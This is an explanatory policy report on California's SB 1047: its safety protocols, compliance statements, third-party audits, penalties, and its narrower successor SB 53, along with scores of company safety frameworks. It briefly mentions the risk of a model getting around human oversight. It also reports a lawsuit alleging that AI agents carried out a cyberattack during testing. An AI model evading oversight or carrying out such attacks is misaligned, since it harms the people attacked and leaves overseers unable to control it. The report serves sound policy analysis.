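# SB 1047's safety protocols, third-party audits and incident reporting

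## What SB 1047 required, of whom, and how it would have been enforced

California's Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, would have placed safety duties on the companies building the most expensive AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced it in February 2024. The Assembly passed it 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's amendments 30 to 9 the next day, according to the legislation tracker FastDemocracy. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, so it never took effect. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mostly to the bill's scope. He argued that rules aimed only at the largest and costliest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored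 whether a system would be used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data, and he wanted regulation with a firmer empirical basis. He raised no complaint about outside audits or incident reports, and he agreed with Wiener that developers must adopt safety protocols.

### Which models, companies and harms

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied its duties to "covered models". A newly trained model was covered if its training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and the computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on additional data, also produced a covered model if a company started from a covered model and used at least 3 × 10^25 operations costing more than $10 million.

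From 2027 the Government Operations Agency, an existing state body, would have reset the operation counts by regulation. It could not have changed the dollar figures, except that they would have been adjusted for inflation. The blogger thezvi, in *Guide to SB 1047*, expected 10^26 operations to cost less than $100 million by 2027. If so, the dollar figure would have determined which models the bill covered, and the agency could have narrowed the bill's reach but not widened it.

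The "developer" was whoever did the initial training, or whoever fine-tuned above the second pair of thresholds. A startup that spent $2 million adapting someone else's covered model would have had no obligations under the developer rules. In June 2024, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) described the bill's target as models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". The companies likely to build them were already known, however. Anthropic (2024), which makes the Claude models, told Newsom in a letter of 21 August that the bill would affect it and other large frontier labs while largely exempting smaller players.

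All the duties were meant to prevent "critical harm", which had a high threshold. The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, if the model carried out the attack or gave precise instructions for it. The same level of harm counted if a model caused it with little human oversight, by doing something that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it. Other grave harms of comparable severity also counted. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harm to which the developer's model had not materially contributed.

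### One model's compliance calendar

If a company had started training a covered model on 1 March 2026 and released it on 1 October, its obligations would have come due roughly as follows.

| When | What the developer would have owed |
|---|---|
| Before 1 March 2026, when training starts | Secure the model against theft and misuse. Build the ability to shut down every copy under its control. Adopt a written safety and security protocol, put senior staff in charge of it, publish a redacted copy and send that copy to the Attorney General. |
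| Before 1 October 2026, when use or release starts | Assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm. Keep test records that outsiders could use to repeat the tests. Take reasonable care over safeguards and over tracing harmful actions back to the model. Hold the model back if the risk is unreasonable. |
| By 31 October 2026 | File a signed statement of compliance with the Attorney General. |
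| Every year | Review the protocol and safeguards. Hire an outside auditor and publish a redacted audit report. File a new statement of compliance while the model remains in use. |
| Within 72 hours of learning of a safety incident | Report it to the Attorney General. |

The October date could easily have been earlier, because the second row of duties applied before any use other than training, reasonable evaluation or legal compliance, including in-house use. If the company had started using the model to write its own software in July, it would have had to complete the assessment and put the safeguards in place before then, and submit the first signed statement within 30 days of starting that use.

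SB 1047 required developers to publish a new redacted version of the protocol within 30 days of any material change. They also had to keep the unredacted protocol, the audit reports and the test records for as long as the model stayed available, plus five years.

### Penalties and injunctions

Section 22606 of the bill let the Attorney General sue over any violation, but the remedies depended on the harm or risk it caused. The state could seek a civil penalty if the violation occurred on or after 1 January 2026 and either caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety. The maximum penalty was 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation and 30% for any later one.

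For a model trained on $200 million of computing, the maximum penalty would have been $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a later one. The calculation excluded salaries, the cost of data and revenue, so a company earning billions from the model would have faced the same maximum as one that had yet to sell anything. The Attorney General could also have sought damages for the harm itself, punitive damages and legal fees.

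Under the bill's wording, a violation that injured even one person could have led to a penalty, whether or not the injury amounted to a critical harm.

Suppose the same developer never sent in its October statement, but nobody was hurt or in danger. The penalty clause would not have applied, because it required harm or danger. The clause on injunctions, which are court orders to do or stop doing something, had no such requirement. The Attorney General could therefore have asked a court to order the filing and make the developer pay the state's legal fees, but apparently could not have obtained a fine.

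Other readers of the bill mostly came to the same view. Acheson, Chou and Epstein, in *California Passes Leading AI Safety Bill, Awaits Governor Approval*, a commentary from the law firm Nelson Mullins, tied the percentage penalties to harm and listed injunctions separately. Their article is imprecise in places (it includes a duty to disclose training data that the bill did not contain), but the unsigned *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* is more explicit. Apart from special penalties for auditors, cloud computing providers and breaches of the whistleblower rules, it confines fines to violations that cause harm or pose an imminent risk.

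*Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), a commentary from the think tank Brookings, said the state could sue only once critical harm was imminent or had already happened. That is hard to reconcile with the bill's text. It also conflicts with the view of Anthropic, which complained in August that the Attorney General could still enforce the entire bill by injunction before anything had gone wrong. Anthropic had earlier asked for weaker enforcement before harm.

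The state would have struggled to get the injunction over a late form. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, which Calvin wrote for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, explains that California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, and calls the bar "high but reachable when truly necessary". A missed filing might therefore have had very little consequence for the developer unless the state could connect it to a real danger.

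Neglecting the protocol would have been riskier over the long run. A developer could have ignored its own protocol for years without a fine, but after an accident that record could have been used as evidence. In judging whether the developer had taken reasonable care, a court could have weighed the quality of its protocol, how faithfully it had followed the protocol, and how both compared with the practice of companies with similarly powerful models.

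### The dispute over acting before harm

The bill's June 2024 draft set nearly the opposite conditions, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The Attorney General could have sought the 10% and 30% penalties without showing harm, but injunctions and damages required harm or an imminent threat. The draft would also have created a Frontier Model Division, a state office to review developers' certifications, accredit auditors and advise the Attorney General on possible violations.

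In a letter of 23 July, Anthropic (2024) opposed this arrangement, which it called pre-harm enforcement. It argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, citing its own experience. Its leaders had spent months on its Responsible Scaling Policy, which calls for stronger safeguards as models become more dangerous, and the first product launch under the policy still exposed many ambiguities. Anthropic argued that a state office with no experience of building frontier models could be wrong about what reduces risk, and that the law would then require companies to put their effort into the wrong precautions.

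Anthropic wanted deterrence instead. Each developer would have to publish a safety plan but could decide its contents. Before any harm, the state could act only if a developer failed to write, publish or carry out its plan or made materially false statements about it, or if there was an imminent catastrophic risk. After a catastrophe, a developer whose defective plan had contributed to it would share the liability, even if someone else had misused the model. An executive who dismissed catastrophic risk could still skip the precautions, but the company would risk that liability.

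Wiener accepted much of this in August. The amendments that Calvin summarized limited civil penalties against developers to cases of harm or imminent risk and removed the penalty of perjury for false certifications. They replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence law. They also abolished the Frontier Model Division and moved its work on compute thresholds, safety guidance and rules for auditors to the Government Operations Agency, under the Board of Frontier Models. The board grew from five members to nine.

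The new version kept some provisions that Anthropic had wanted changed, including injunctions before harm and the 72-hour reporting deadline, which the company had asked to extend to 15 days. Anthropic also worried that state rules for auditors might indirectly bring back prescriptive enforcement. It judged the new version to be about halfway between the original and its own proposal, and said the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain of this.

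Supporters of earlier enforcement thought the compromise conceded too much. thezvi, who favored the bill overall, found it "rather scary" to withhold serious fines until after large harms had occurred. Brookings overstated the amendment's effect on the state's right to sue, but reasonably judged that it significantly reduced the bill's protective power. Fines cannot reverse mass casualties, and for the $200 million model, the maximum first penalty of $20 million is only 4% of the $500 million in damage at which a cyberattack starts to count as a critical harm. The developer could also have owed damages, but its assets would have limited how much it could pay.

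After the veto, Senator Wiener said in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* that nobody can enforce AI companies' voluntary promises, which "rarely work out well for the public". Newsom, despite his veto, agreed that California could not afford to wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

Another option was tougher liability after harm occurs. In *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, which discusses a spring draft of the bill, Weil (2024) argued that developers should be strictly liable for the harms their frontier models cause, whether or not they had been careless. The state would then not have to decide which precautions are right, but victims would still depend on the developer being able to pay.

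Anthropic's argument is strong against letting officials dictate the contents of a safety plan in a young field, but much weaker against fining a developer that publishes no plan at all, since officials can check whether a document exists without settled science. The company's own July proposal kept that kind of enforcement. The August amendments removed the fine in both cases, so a developer that published nothing got the same protection as one that had made a defensible but mistaken technical choice. Anthropic also expected the scientific uncertainty to ease, suggesting in August 2024 that prescriptive rules could make more sense in as little as two to three years, in 2026 or 2027.

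### SB 53, the narrower successor

In September 2025, Newsom signed a second Wiener bill, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It keeps the 10^26 threshold but drops the training-cost test, and reserves its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Those developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) called the approach "very light-touch" because developers must disclose how they handle the risk, but the law sets no standard for how well they must do it. Late amendments removed a planned audit requirement and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. However, the penalty is for noncompliance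 itself, according to the California Legislature's digest of the bill. A large developer that fails to publish its framework can therefore be fined even if nobody has been hurt, which the final version of SB 1047 would not have allowed.

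## The written safety protocol and the signed compliance statement

A company planning to start training a covered model on 1 March 2026 would have needed a finished safety and security protocol by then, months before it had a model to test. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the enrolled version of SB 1047, listed nine things the protocol had to contain. It also had to state that nobody could train, run, possess or give outsiders access to the model without complying with the protocol.

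### The nine required contents

The developer had to set out protections that, if carried out successfully, would satisfy its duty to take reasonable care not to produce a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm (item A). It also had to explain in detail how it would meet its obligations under the law (F) and put the required safeguards in place (G). The bill named no particular safeguard. According to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, developers could choose their own methods, for example to achieve adequate cybersecurity, as long as those methods amounted to reasonable care.

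The testing items were more demanding. The developer needed a procedure for judging whether the model, or any version derived from it, posed an unreasonable risk (C). The procedure could take safeguards into account, so a model's reliable refusal of dangerous requests could count in its favor. The developer also had to explain how its tests dealt with later changes to the model (D), such as fine-tuning it, connecting it to new tools or removing its safeguards. Testing the model only with its safeguards in place would not have been enough, because a thief or a customer might remove them. The tests also had to address the possibility that someone could use the model to modify AI models, or to build another covered model, in a way that might lead to critical harm (E).

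Item H required the protocol to describe in detail the conditions under which the developer would order a full shutdown, which would also have halted any training. The developer could choose these conditions. It also had to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure, because hospitals or power companies might depend on the model by then.

Finally, the protocol had to describe how the developer could change it (I). The bill set no minimum requirements for this procedure either, so a company could have let its chief executive rewrite the whole document in a day if the written procedure allowed it.

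Item B governed the wording of all this. The developer had to state its requirements objectively, and in enough detail that it or a third party could "readily ascertain" whether it had followed them. Suppose one company's protocol contained this invented clause:

> We will carry out appropriate testing for biological risks before major releases and consider further safeguards where warranted.

Another company's version might have read:

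> Before any release, six outside virologists will each spend 40 hours trying to get help with a listed pathogen from a copy of the model with its refusal training removed. If two or more complete any task on the restricted list, the chief safety officer will block the release and record the decision within two working days.

Nobody could prove a breach of the first clause, because the company would decide which tests were appropriate, which releases were major and when more safeguards were warranted. An outsider could check compliance with the second clause against contracts, time sheets, test results and a dated decision.

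A clause can be easy to check and still be too lax. For example, six virologists might be too few, or the task list might leave out the most dangerous step. Item B would not have caught such a problem, but Item A might have, because it required protections that amounted to reasonable care.

### Following, changing and publishing the protocol

SB 1047 would have required a developer to implement its safety protocol "as written". A manager who thought a required step was a waste of money could not have skipped it unless the company first amended the protocol through its own amendment procedure. The developer would also have had to put senior staff in charge of making employees and contractors comply, and of monitoring and reporting on how the protocol was carried out.

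The developer would have had to review the protocol each year in light of the model's capabilities and the industry's best practices. It would also have had to keep the full text, with the date of every revision, for as long as the model was on the market and for five years afterward. Investigators could then have determined which version was in force when an accident happened.

A developer would have had to publish changes to its protocol within a month, but would not have had to explain them, even if it had loosened its shutdown conditions.

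The bill allowed redactions only where they were reasonably necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets or information confidential under state or federal law. In the virologist clause, the company could probably have redacted the pathogen and the task list on public safety grounds. It would have had more trouble justifying redacting the number of experts, and the bill did not allow redactions just to avoid embarrassment.

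The Attorney General could have obtained the full text on request. The bill exempted that copy from California's public records law, so a journalist could not have used the law to get it. Ordinary readers could not have told whether the company had redacted too much, although Calvin expected the outside auditors to help with this.

Publication was a late addition to the bill. The version of 3 July 2024 would have required developers to send the protocol to the Frontier Model Division, and any update within 10 business days, but not to publish either. Anthropic asked that month for a redacted public version instead, and the August amendments included this change.

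### The protocol as evidence of reasonable care

A court could have considered the protocol's quality, how closely the developer followed it, how the developer compared with similar developers, and how rigorously it had investigated, documented and managed the risk. All of these were "relevant but not conclusive", so neither an excellent protocol nor a poor one would have decided the case on its own.

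Suppose the second company hired three virologists instead of six, and a terrorist later used its model to make a pathogen. The state could have proved the shortfall from the contracts alone, but the company could still have argued that three more experts would have found nothing. The state would have had more trouble proving that the competitor with the vague clause broke a promise, but it could have cited the virologist clause as an example of what a comparable developer could write.

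A company worried about lawsuits therefore had some reason to write a vague protocol, but item B limited how vague it could be. However, because the protocol was compared with those of other developers, a thin one would have counted as "comparable" if the whole industry had written thin protocols.

### What the officer would have signed

The chief technology officer or someone more senior would have had to sign every statement of compliance. The first would have been due within 30 days of the model's first use or release, and the rest yearly after that. A company that released a lightly fine-tuned version of the same model would not have needed a separate first statement for it.

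The statement had three required parts:

- an assessment of the critical harms the model could reasonably cause or materially enable, how serious they might be, and the outcome of the assessment made before release;
- an assessment of the risk that following the protocol might not be enough to prevent those harms;
- an account of how the officer had verified compliance, covering the documents reviewed, the testing done to support the statement and contact details for any outsiders relied on.

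Unusually, an officer would have had to put in writing how the company's plan might fail, as well as declare that the company had followed it. That could have been awkward for the company in a later lawsuit. The bill did not require the company to publish the statement. But it exempted only the protocol and the audit report from the public records law, so a member of the public might have been able to request the statement, unless another exemption in that law applied.

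In the July draft, the officer would have certified compliance under penalty of perjury. Some opponents told developers that this could send them to prison for mistakes. Brookings treated that as a misrepresentation and named the startup accelerator Y Combinator among those who had spread the idea that developers could be jailed. The *Section-By-Section Summary* described the offense as intentionally lying on a business statement, which is different from making an honest error about a model.

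The August amendments removed the penalty of perjury from the compliance statements. The replacement was weaker than Tech Policy Press made it sound when it reported that civil penalties had replaced criminal ones. Because the bill limited fines, a false statement that endangered nobody would apparently not have led to a fine under the bill itself. Calvin noted that the new statements fell in line with existing law on submitting false documents to a public agency.

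### Voluntary frameworks and the "wet clay" objection

The idea of a written safety plan came from the industry. When the Assembly passed the bill, Senator Scott Wiener said in a press release from his office that it "codifies commitments that the largest AI companies have already voluntarily made". Anthropic's July letter listed its own Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and the AGI Readiness Policy of the startup Magic. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies had promised to publish such plans. The plans all had the company test each new generation of models for the ability to cause a catastrophe, and tighten its safeguards when a model crossed a threshold.

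SB 1047 would have made following a safety plan a legal duty, both for companies that had already promised to do so and for those that had not. Anthropic told Newsom in August 2024 that some companies still had no plan and others had been vague about theirs. It wrote that nothing prevented them from misleading the public about their plans or test results. Anthropic had already used its own policy for two major product launches and found it a reasonable burden for a company able to train a covered model.

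Anthropic was much less happy with the level of detail required by the July draft. It wrote that plans of this kind "are wet clay" and that rules that were too prescriptive could lock the industry into poor practices. The draft required the protocol to identify, before training, specific tests and what results would be enough to show the model was safe enough, in enough detail for third parties to replicate the procedure. Anthropic replied that a training run can last several months, and that a company cannot describe every later test completely and reproducibly beforehand.

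The August amendments largely addressed the second complaint. The protocol now had to identify a testing procedure, and the detailed record of tests and results was due before use or release, when the developer would have a model to test. Developers had to make this record "as and when reasonably possible". The enrolled bill also exempted reasonable evaluation from the duties that applied before use. Anthropic had warned that the earlier wording might stop outsiders from testing a model until someone had already tested it.

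The enrolled text makes the fear of locking in bad practices less credible. It left developers free to choose their tests, safeguards and shutdown conditions, and required them to revisit those choices every year. In its own August letter, Anthropic described the details of the protocols as up to the companies. That slightly overstates their freedom, since items A and B still set a standard for the contents, but companies could have changed their plans fairly easily.

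### SB 53's frontier AI frameworks

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) keeps the written plan but renames it the frontier AI framework. In it, large developers must describe how they approach ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, security for unreleased models, incident response and internal governance. The bill goes further than SB 1047's list by requiring them to describe how they manage catastrophic risk from using their models in-house, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

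| | SB 1047's protocol | SB 53's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for the contents | Protections that would amount to reasonable care | The developer's own approach to each topic |
| Wording | Objective enough for a third party to check | No rule |
| Shutdown conditions | Required in detail | Not among the ten topics |
| Material changes | New public copy within 30 days | New public copy within 30 days, with a justification |
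| Redactions | No explanation required | The developer must describe and justify them as far as it safely can |
| Assurance of compliance | Yearly statement signed by a senior officer | Ban on materially false or misleading statements, except reasonable ones made in good faith |

An earlier version of SB 53 still used the term "safety and security protocols". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists converting these protocols into frameworks among the changes lawmakers made to address opposition.

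SB 53 handles changes and redactions better than SB 1047 would have, but it sets no standard for the contents, which gives developers a reason to write vaguely. A developer can be fined for breaking a specific promise, such as one of six virologists, but a promise to "consider" outside testing commits it to almost nothing.

### How company frameworks scored

Researchers have measured how loosely companies write their safety frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published frameworks of 12 companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study for SaferAI, an organization that assesses AI risk management. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analyzing them, treating them and governing the whole process. A framework could score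 from 0%, for no mention, to 100% on each criterion.

Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI (33%), G42 (24%), Meta (21%), Google DeepMind (20%), Microsoft and Amazon (18% each), xAI and NVIDIA (16% each), Magic (11%), Naver (10%) and Cohere (8%). The median was 18%. A company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most of the 12 could have improved a great deal by copying the others. Six other companies, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had promised to publish a framework but had not done so.

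These grades are harsh and use a deliberately aspirational scale. They do not measure compliance with either California bill. Stelling and colleagues graded documents, so a careful company that publishes little could score below a careless one that promises a lot. They disclosed that SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, which came third. Anthropic's grades predate the third version of its policy, released in February 2026.

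Some of the findings concern practices that SB 1047 would have required. Seven of the 12 companies scored 10% or less on explaining how their tests account for improvements made to a model after training, which is close to the subject of item D. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, which would have been hard to reconcile with items B and H. Eight scored zero on having an executive in charge of risk. A court that compared a developer's protocol with documents like these would have been applying a low standard.

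Companies also revised their frameworks, sometimes weakening them. In February 2025 xAI committed to having outside experts test its safeguards by attacking them. By August it had removed that commitment and changed "would" to "may" in several places. Google DeepMind stopped naming the internal councils that oversee its framework. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes, whereas Anthropic published long explanations when it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a justification for any material change, but it sets no standard for the quality of that justification.

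A written framework also reveals little about what happens inside a company. OpenAI had published a framework and earned the second-highest score in the study. In November 2026 California sued the company over a cyberattack that its AI agents had carried out during testing that July. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies while assuring the public that it had strict controls. The caption cites California's unfair competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53.

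## Annual third-party audits and the objection that no standards existed

From 1 January 2026, SB 1047 would also have required every developer of a covered model to hire a third-party auditor each year, because the officer who signed the statement of compliance would still have worked for the company. The auditor would have checked compliance with all of section 22603, which contained the duties on protocols, testing, safeguards and incident reports, and the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

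### How an audit would have worked

The developer would have chosen the auditor and presumably paid for the audit. The bill required the audit to be "independent" but did not define the word. Until the state wrote its own rules, it was unclear whether a firm could audit a protocol it had helped write. This could easily have come up, since few organizations know the field well. SaferAI, for example, helped write G42's safety framework and later graded it.

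The audit clause did not mention release, so a company that spent all of 2026 training a covered model would apparently have needed an auditor that year.

The auditor would have had access to unredacted materials "as necessary" for the work, such as the full protocol and the detailed test records. But the clause gave the auditor no express right to question employees or run new tests on the model, and it did not specify who would settle a dispute over what was necessary.

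The auditor's report had to contain four things:

- a detailed assessment of the steps the developer had taken to comply;
- any violations the auditor had found, with any recommendations for improvement;
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance had real power;
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

If the company with the virologist clause had hired only three of the six virologists, an auditor who noticed would have had to report the violation. For the section on internal controls, the auditor might have asked whether the chief safety officer could block a release in practice, or whether the chief executive had overruled the last attempt.

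The developer would then have redacted the auditor's report itself, on the same three grounds that applied to the protocol. It would have published the redacted report and sent a copy to the Attorney General, who could have asked for the full text. The auditor could hardly have checked redactions made after it wrote the report, so checking them would have been left to the Attorney General or the next year's auditor.

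A developer could have released a model and kept selling access to it even if an auditor's report listed ten violations, unless the model posed an unreasonable risk or a court intervened. Anthropic noted in its 21 August letter to Newsom, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), that the bill required developers to undergo audits but not to adopt the recommendations. Still, a published list of unfixed violations would have been useful evidence for anyone who later argued that the developer had not taken reasonable care.

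### Penalties on auditors

The bill would have banned auditors from knowingly making a material misrepresentation in a report. The Attorney General could have sought a fine for that, or for an intentional or reckless violation of the other audit rules, but not for missing a serious problem through ordinary carelessness. The maximum fine was $50,000 for a first violation, $100,000 for a later one and $10 million in total for related violations.

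Under SB 1047, an auditor who did the job recklessly could have been fined $50,000 even if nobody was at risk, but a developer that never hired an auditor could apparently have been fined only if the violation hurt someone or created an imminent danger.

Two cross-references in the clauses also appear to be wrong. Section 22603(e)(2) required auditors to follow the regulations issued under subdivision (d) of section 11547.6, but that subdivision dealt with the computing thresholds for covered models, and the audit regulations were in subdivision (e). The penalty clause, section 22606(a)(3), applied to auditors who violated paragraph (6) of section 22603(e), but that paragraph set out the developer's duty to publish the report. The ban on misrepresentation was in paragraph (7).

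The two slips probably would not have mattered much. Subdivision (e) specifies which audits its regulations apply to, and an auditor who knowingly lied would have committed an intentional violation anyway. Read literally, the $50,000 figure applies only to first violations by cloud computing providers, although the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* treats it as covering auditors.

### From a certificate to a report

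The June 2024 draft would have given auditors far more power. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June, developers would have needed a certificate of compliance before using or releasing a covered model, starting in 2028. The certificate had to come from an auditor accredited by the Frontier Model Division, a proposed state office that lawmakers later cut from the bill.

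The committee denied that the bill created "a state-sponsored licensing regime". The denial was fair in that no state office would have approved individual models, but a private firm with state accreditation could have stopped a release by refusing to sign.

That power lasted about two weeks, until the draft of 3 July, in which the California Legislature replaced the certificate and the accreditation scheme with a yearly audit.

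| | June 2024 draft | 3 July draft | Enrolled bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| First audits | 2028 | 2028 | 2026 |
| Auditor's product | Certificate of compliance | Yearly report | Yearly report |
| Required before use or release | Yes | No | No |
| State control of auditors | Accreditation for three years at a time | Guidance on best practices | Binding rules, due by 1 January 2027 |
| Recipient | Frontier Model Division | Frontier Model Division | The public and the Attorney General, with redactions |

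In August, lawmakers moved the start date for audits from 2028 to 2026. They amended the bill on 19 August and again on 22 August, and the California Legislature's text of 22 August has the earlier date. Calvin's overview of the amendments announced on 15 August describes the binding rules and the new penalties for auditors, but does not mention the earlier start.

### A year of audits before the rules

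The Government Operations Agency would have had until 1 January 2027 to issue binding rules for the audits. That was a year before the audits were originally set to begin, but their start was moved forward from 2028 to 1 January 2026, a year ahead of the deadline for the rules. A company that started training on 1 March 2026 could therefore have gone through its entire first audit without them.

The agency could have finished the audit rules early, but probably not by much. The Board of Frontier Models had to approve them before they took effect, but its nine seats would not have existed until January 2026, and five of the members needed Senate confirmation. The bill included no fallback if the audit rules were late, although it would have kept the old computing thresholds in force if the agency was late in updating them.

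In the meantime, the developer had to hire an auditor whose work was "consistent with best practices for auditors". Financial auditors and computer security assessors already had practices that would carry over, such as staying independent of the client, checking claims against documents and recording how they reached a finding. These would have helped an auditor judge whether a company had restricted access to its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but would have helped much less in judging whether its biological tests were good enough.

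The bill also set no deadline for the audit report. A developer might have hired its first auditor in December 2026 and left most of the audit until 2027, when the rules should have been ready.

### What the critics of 2024 objected to

Critics made several different complaints about missing standards, and most were not about auditors. The broadest was that there was no accepted way to measure the risks. In SIIA's *Request for Veto of SB 1047* (2024), a letter of 30 August, the Software & Information Industry Association and the Consumer Technology Association argued that the bill assumed that standards existed for measuring the risk of misuse and error in frontier models. "That is simply not the case," they wrote, describing the relevant measurement science as being in its infancy.

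The two associations objected that developers would face liability for risks they could not reliably measure. Their letter does not mention audits.

Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, had also told Wiener in a letter on 7 August that the science was immature. The bill still scheduled the first audits for 2028 at that point, so she could not have been objecting to the 2026 start. A letter sent to Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas on 19 August said the new amendments added flexibility and clarity, but that there were still "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill" (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024).

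Another complaint was that the bill was vague. In the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert*, a business coalition asked whether releasing a model could ever count as "reasonable care" if the developer could not rule out a catastrophe caused by someone else. This objection also concerned developers' duties, and the coalition did not mention auditors.

Anthropic pointed out in its August letter that auditors would have to measure compliance with every requirement of SB 1047, including the duty of reasonable care. Courts usually decide what reasonable care means after a particular injury has occurred. Under the bill, a private auditor would have had to judge it every year, before any injury, while following rules from a state agency. Anthropic therefore worried that the audits could bring a return to prescriptive enforcement and, if the state handled the arrangement badly, might not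 focus on "the core safety aspects of the bill".

Anthropic did not oppose audits in principle. It thought this arrangement was unlikely to lead to unnecessary enforcement, and the same letter lists third-party auditors among the ways to keep regulation adaptable in a fast-moving field.

The narrower claim, that there were no auditing standards and no profession to apply them, came up later in a dispute over AB 1405, a California bill to register AI auditors. According to the news site Citizen Portal, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill "premature" because the field had no objective standards and no professional framework for judging auditors. She warned that a registry without clear standards would create distrust. The lack of standards is a better argument against SB 1047's audit clause than anything in the two industry letters of August 2024.

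### How good were the replies?

The bill's drafters had an answer to each of these complaints, though the answers vary in strength.

One reply to the objection was that the state would write the missing standards. Its audit rules had to take account of existing standards and be consistent with guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the U.S. AI Safety Institute within it. Critics could hardly object to that choice, because SIIA wanted the same institute to develop the standards, and the Chamber's coalition cited its draft guidance of July 2024 as proof that the federal government was acting. But if the federal guidance was thin, it would not have given California much to build on. This reply also didn't solve the problem for the 2026 audits.

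The requirement that protocols be checkable was a stronger answer to the objection, because an auditor can check whether a company kept its promises without a science of catastrophic risk. But the audit also covered whether the protocol's protections amounted to reasonable care. If a protocol had promised six virologists, an auditor could have counted them, but the count would not have shown whether six was enough. SIIA's complaint about measurement was aimed at developers, but it applies fully to this part of the audit.

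Another hope was that mandatory audits would create a profession of AI auditors, since few people train for that work while no company has to hire them. Anthropic thought that good implementation could lead to well-defined standards for auditors and "a well-functioning audit ecosystem". thezvi put less weight on auditors' expertise. He valued the yearly audit as part of a system of disclosure that would let outsiders notice when a company was cutting corners and put pressure on it, and even a crude audit could do some of that.

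The argument about demand is plausible, but it supports announcing a requirement early and starting it late. The June and July drafts did this, giving more than three years' notice. The enrolled bill would have left about 15 months between the governor's deadline to act on it and the start of the audit requirement. The lack of standards was therefore a fairly strong objection to the 2026 date, but a weaker one to requiring audits at all.

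### Audit laws after the veto

In July 2025, California's lawmakers added yearly audits to SB 53, in line with the recommendations of an expert group that Newsom had convened after vetoing SB 1047. The audits would have started in 2030, later than under SB 1047, to give what the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the "nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow.

The SB 53 clause was narrower as well. Auditors would have assessed whether developers complied with their own safety protocols, the part of auditing that needs the least new science. The clause would have addressed much of Anthropic's concern about reasonable care, but lawmakers dropped it before the bill passed.

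The final SB 53 relies more on what companies report about themselves. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, developers give the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of their own risk assessments for models they use internally.

Illinois went further in 2026 with a law that requires audits from 2028, the same start year that SB 1047's June and July drafts set. Critics complained that nobody was qualified to do the audits. That was a reasonable description of 2026, but the law gives firms time to hire and train people. It is unclear whether they will do so before 2028.

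Newsom then signed two bills in September 2026 on the supply of standards and auditors. *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), a July analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists the first bill's subject as a California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission and AI safety standards. Two years after SB 1047 passed, the state was still setting up a body for the kind of work that SB 1047 would have required the Government Operations Agency to finish by January 2027.

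The second was AB 1405. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)*, the 2025 version would require anyone carrying out a state-mandated AI audit to enroll with the Government Operations Agency from 2027, pay a fee and provide details of their auditing protocols. The agency would keep any reports about an auditor for as long as the auditor stayed enrolled, plus 10 years. Auditors would not be allowed to stop their employees from reporting violations to the authorities, according to an analysis of the bill from the California Legislature.

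Those rules only partly address Bennett's concern. A register lets buyers see who the auditors are and gives people somewhere to complain, but it does not show whether an auditor can judge a test for biological weapons risk. The rules also apply only where another state law requires an independent audit, and SB 53 does not require one.

### What outside reviewers can establish

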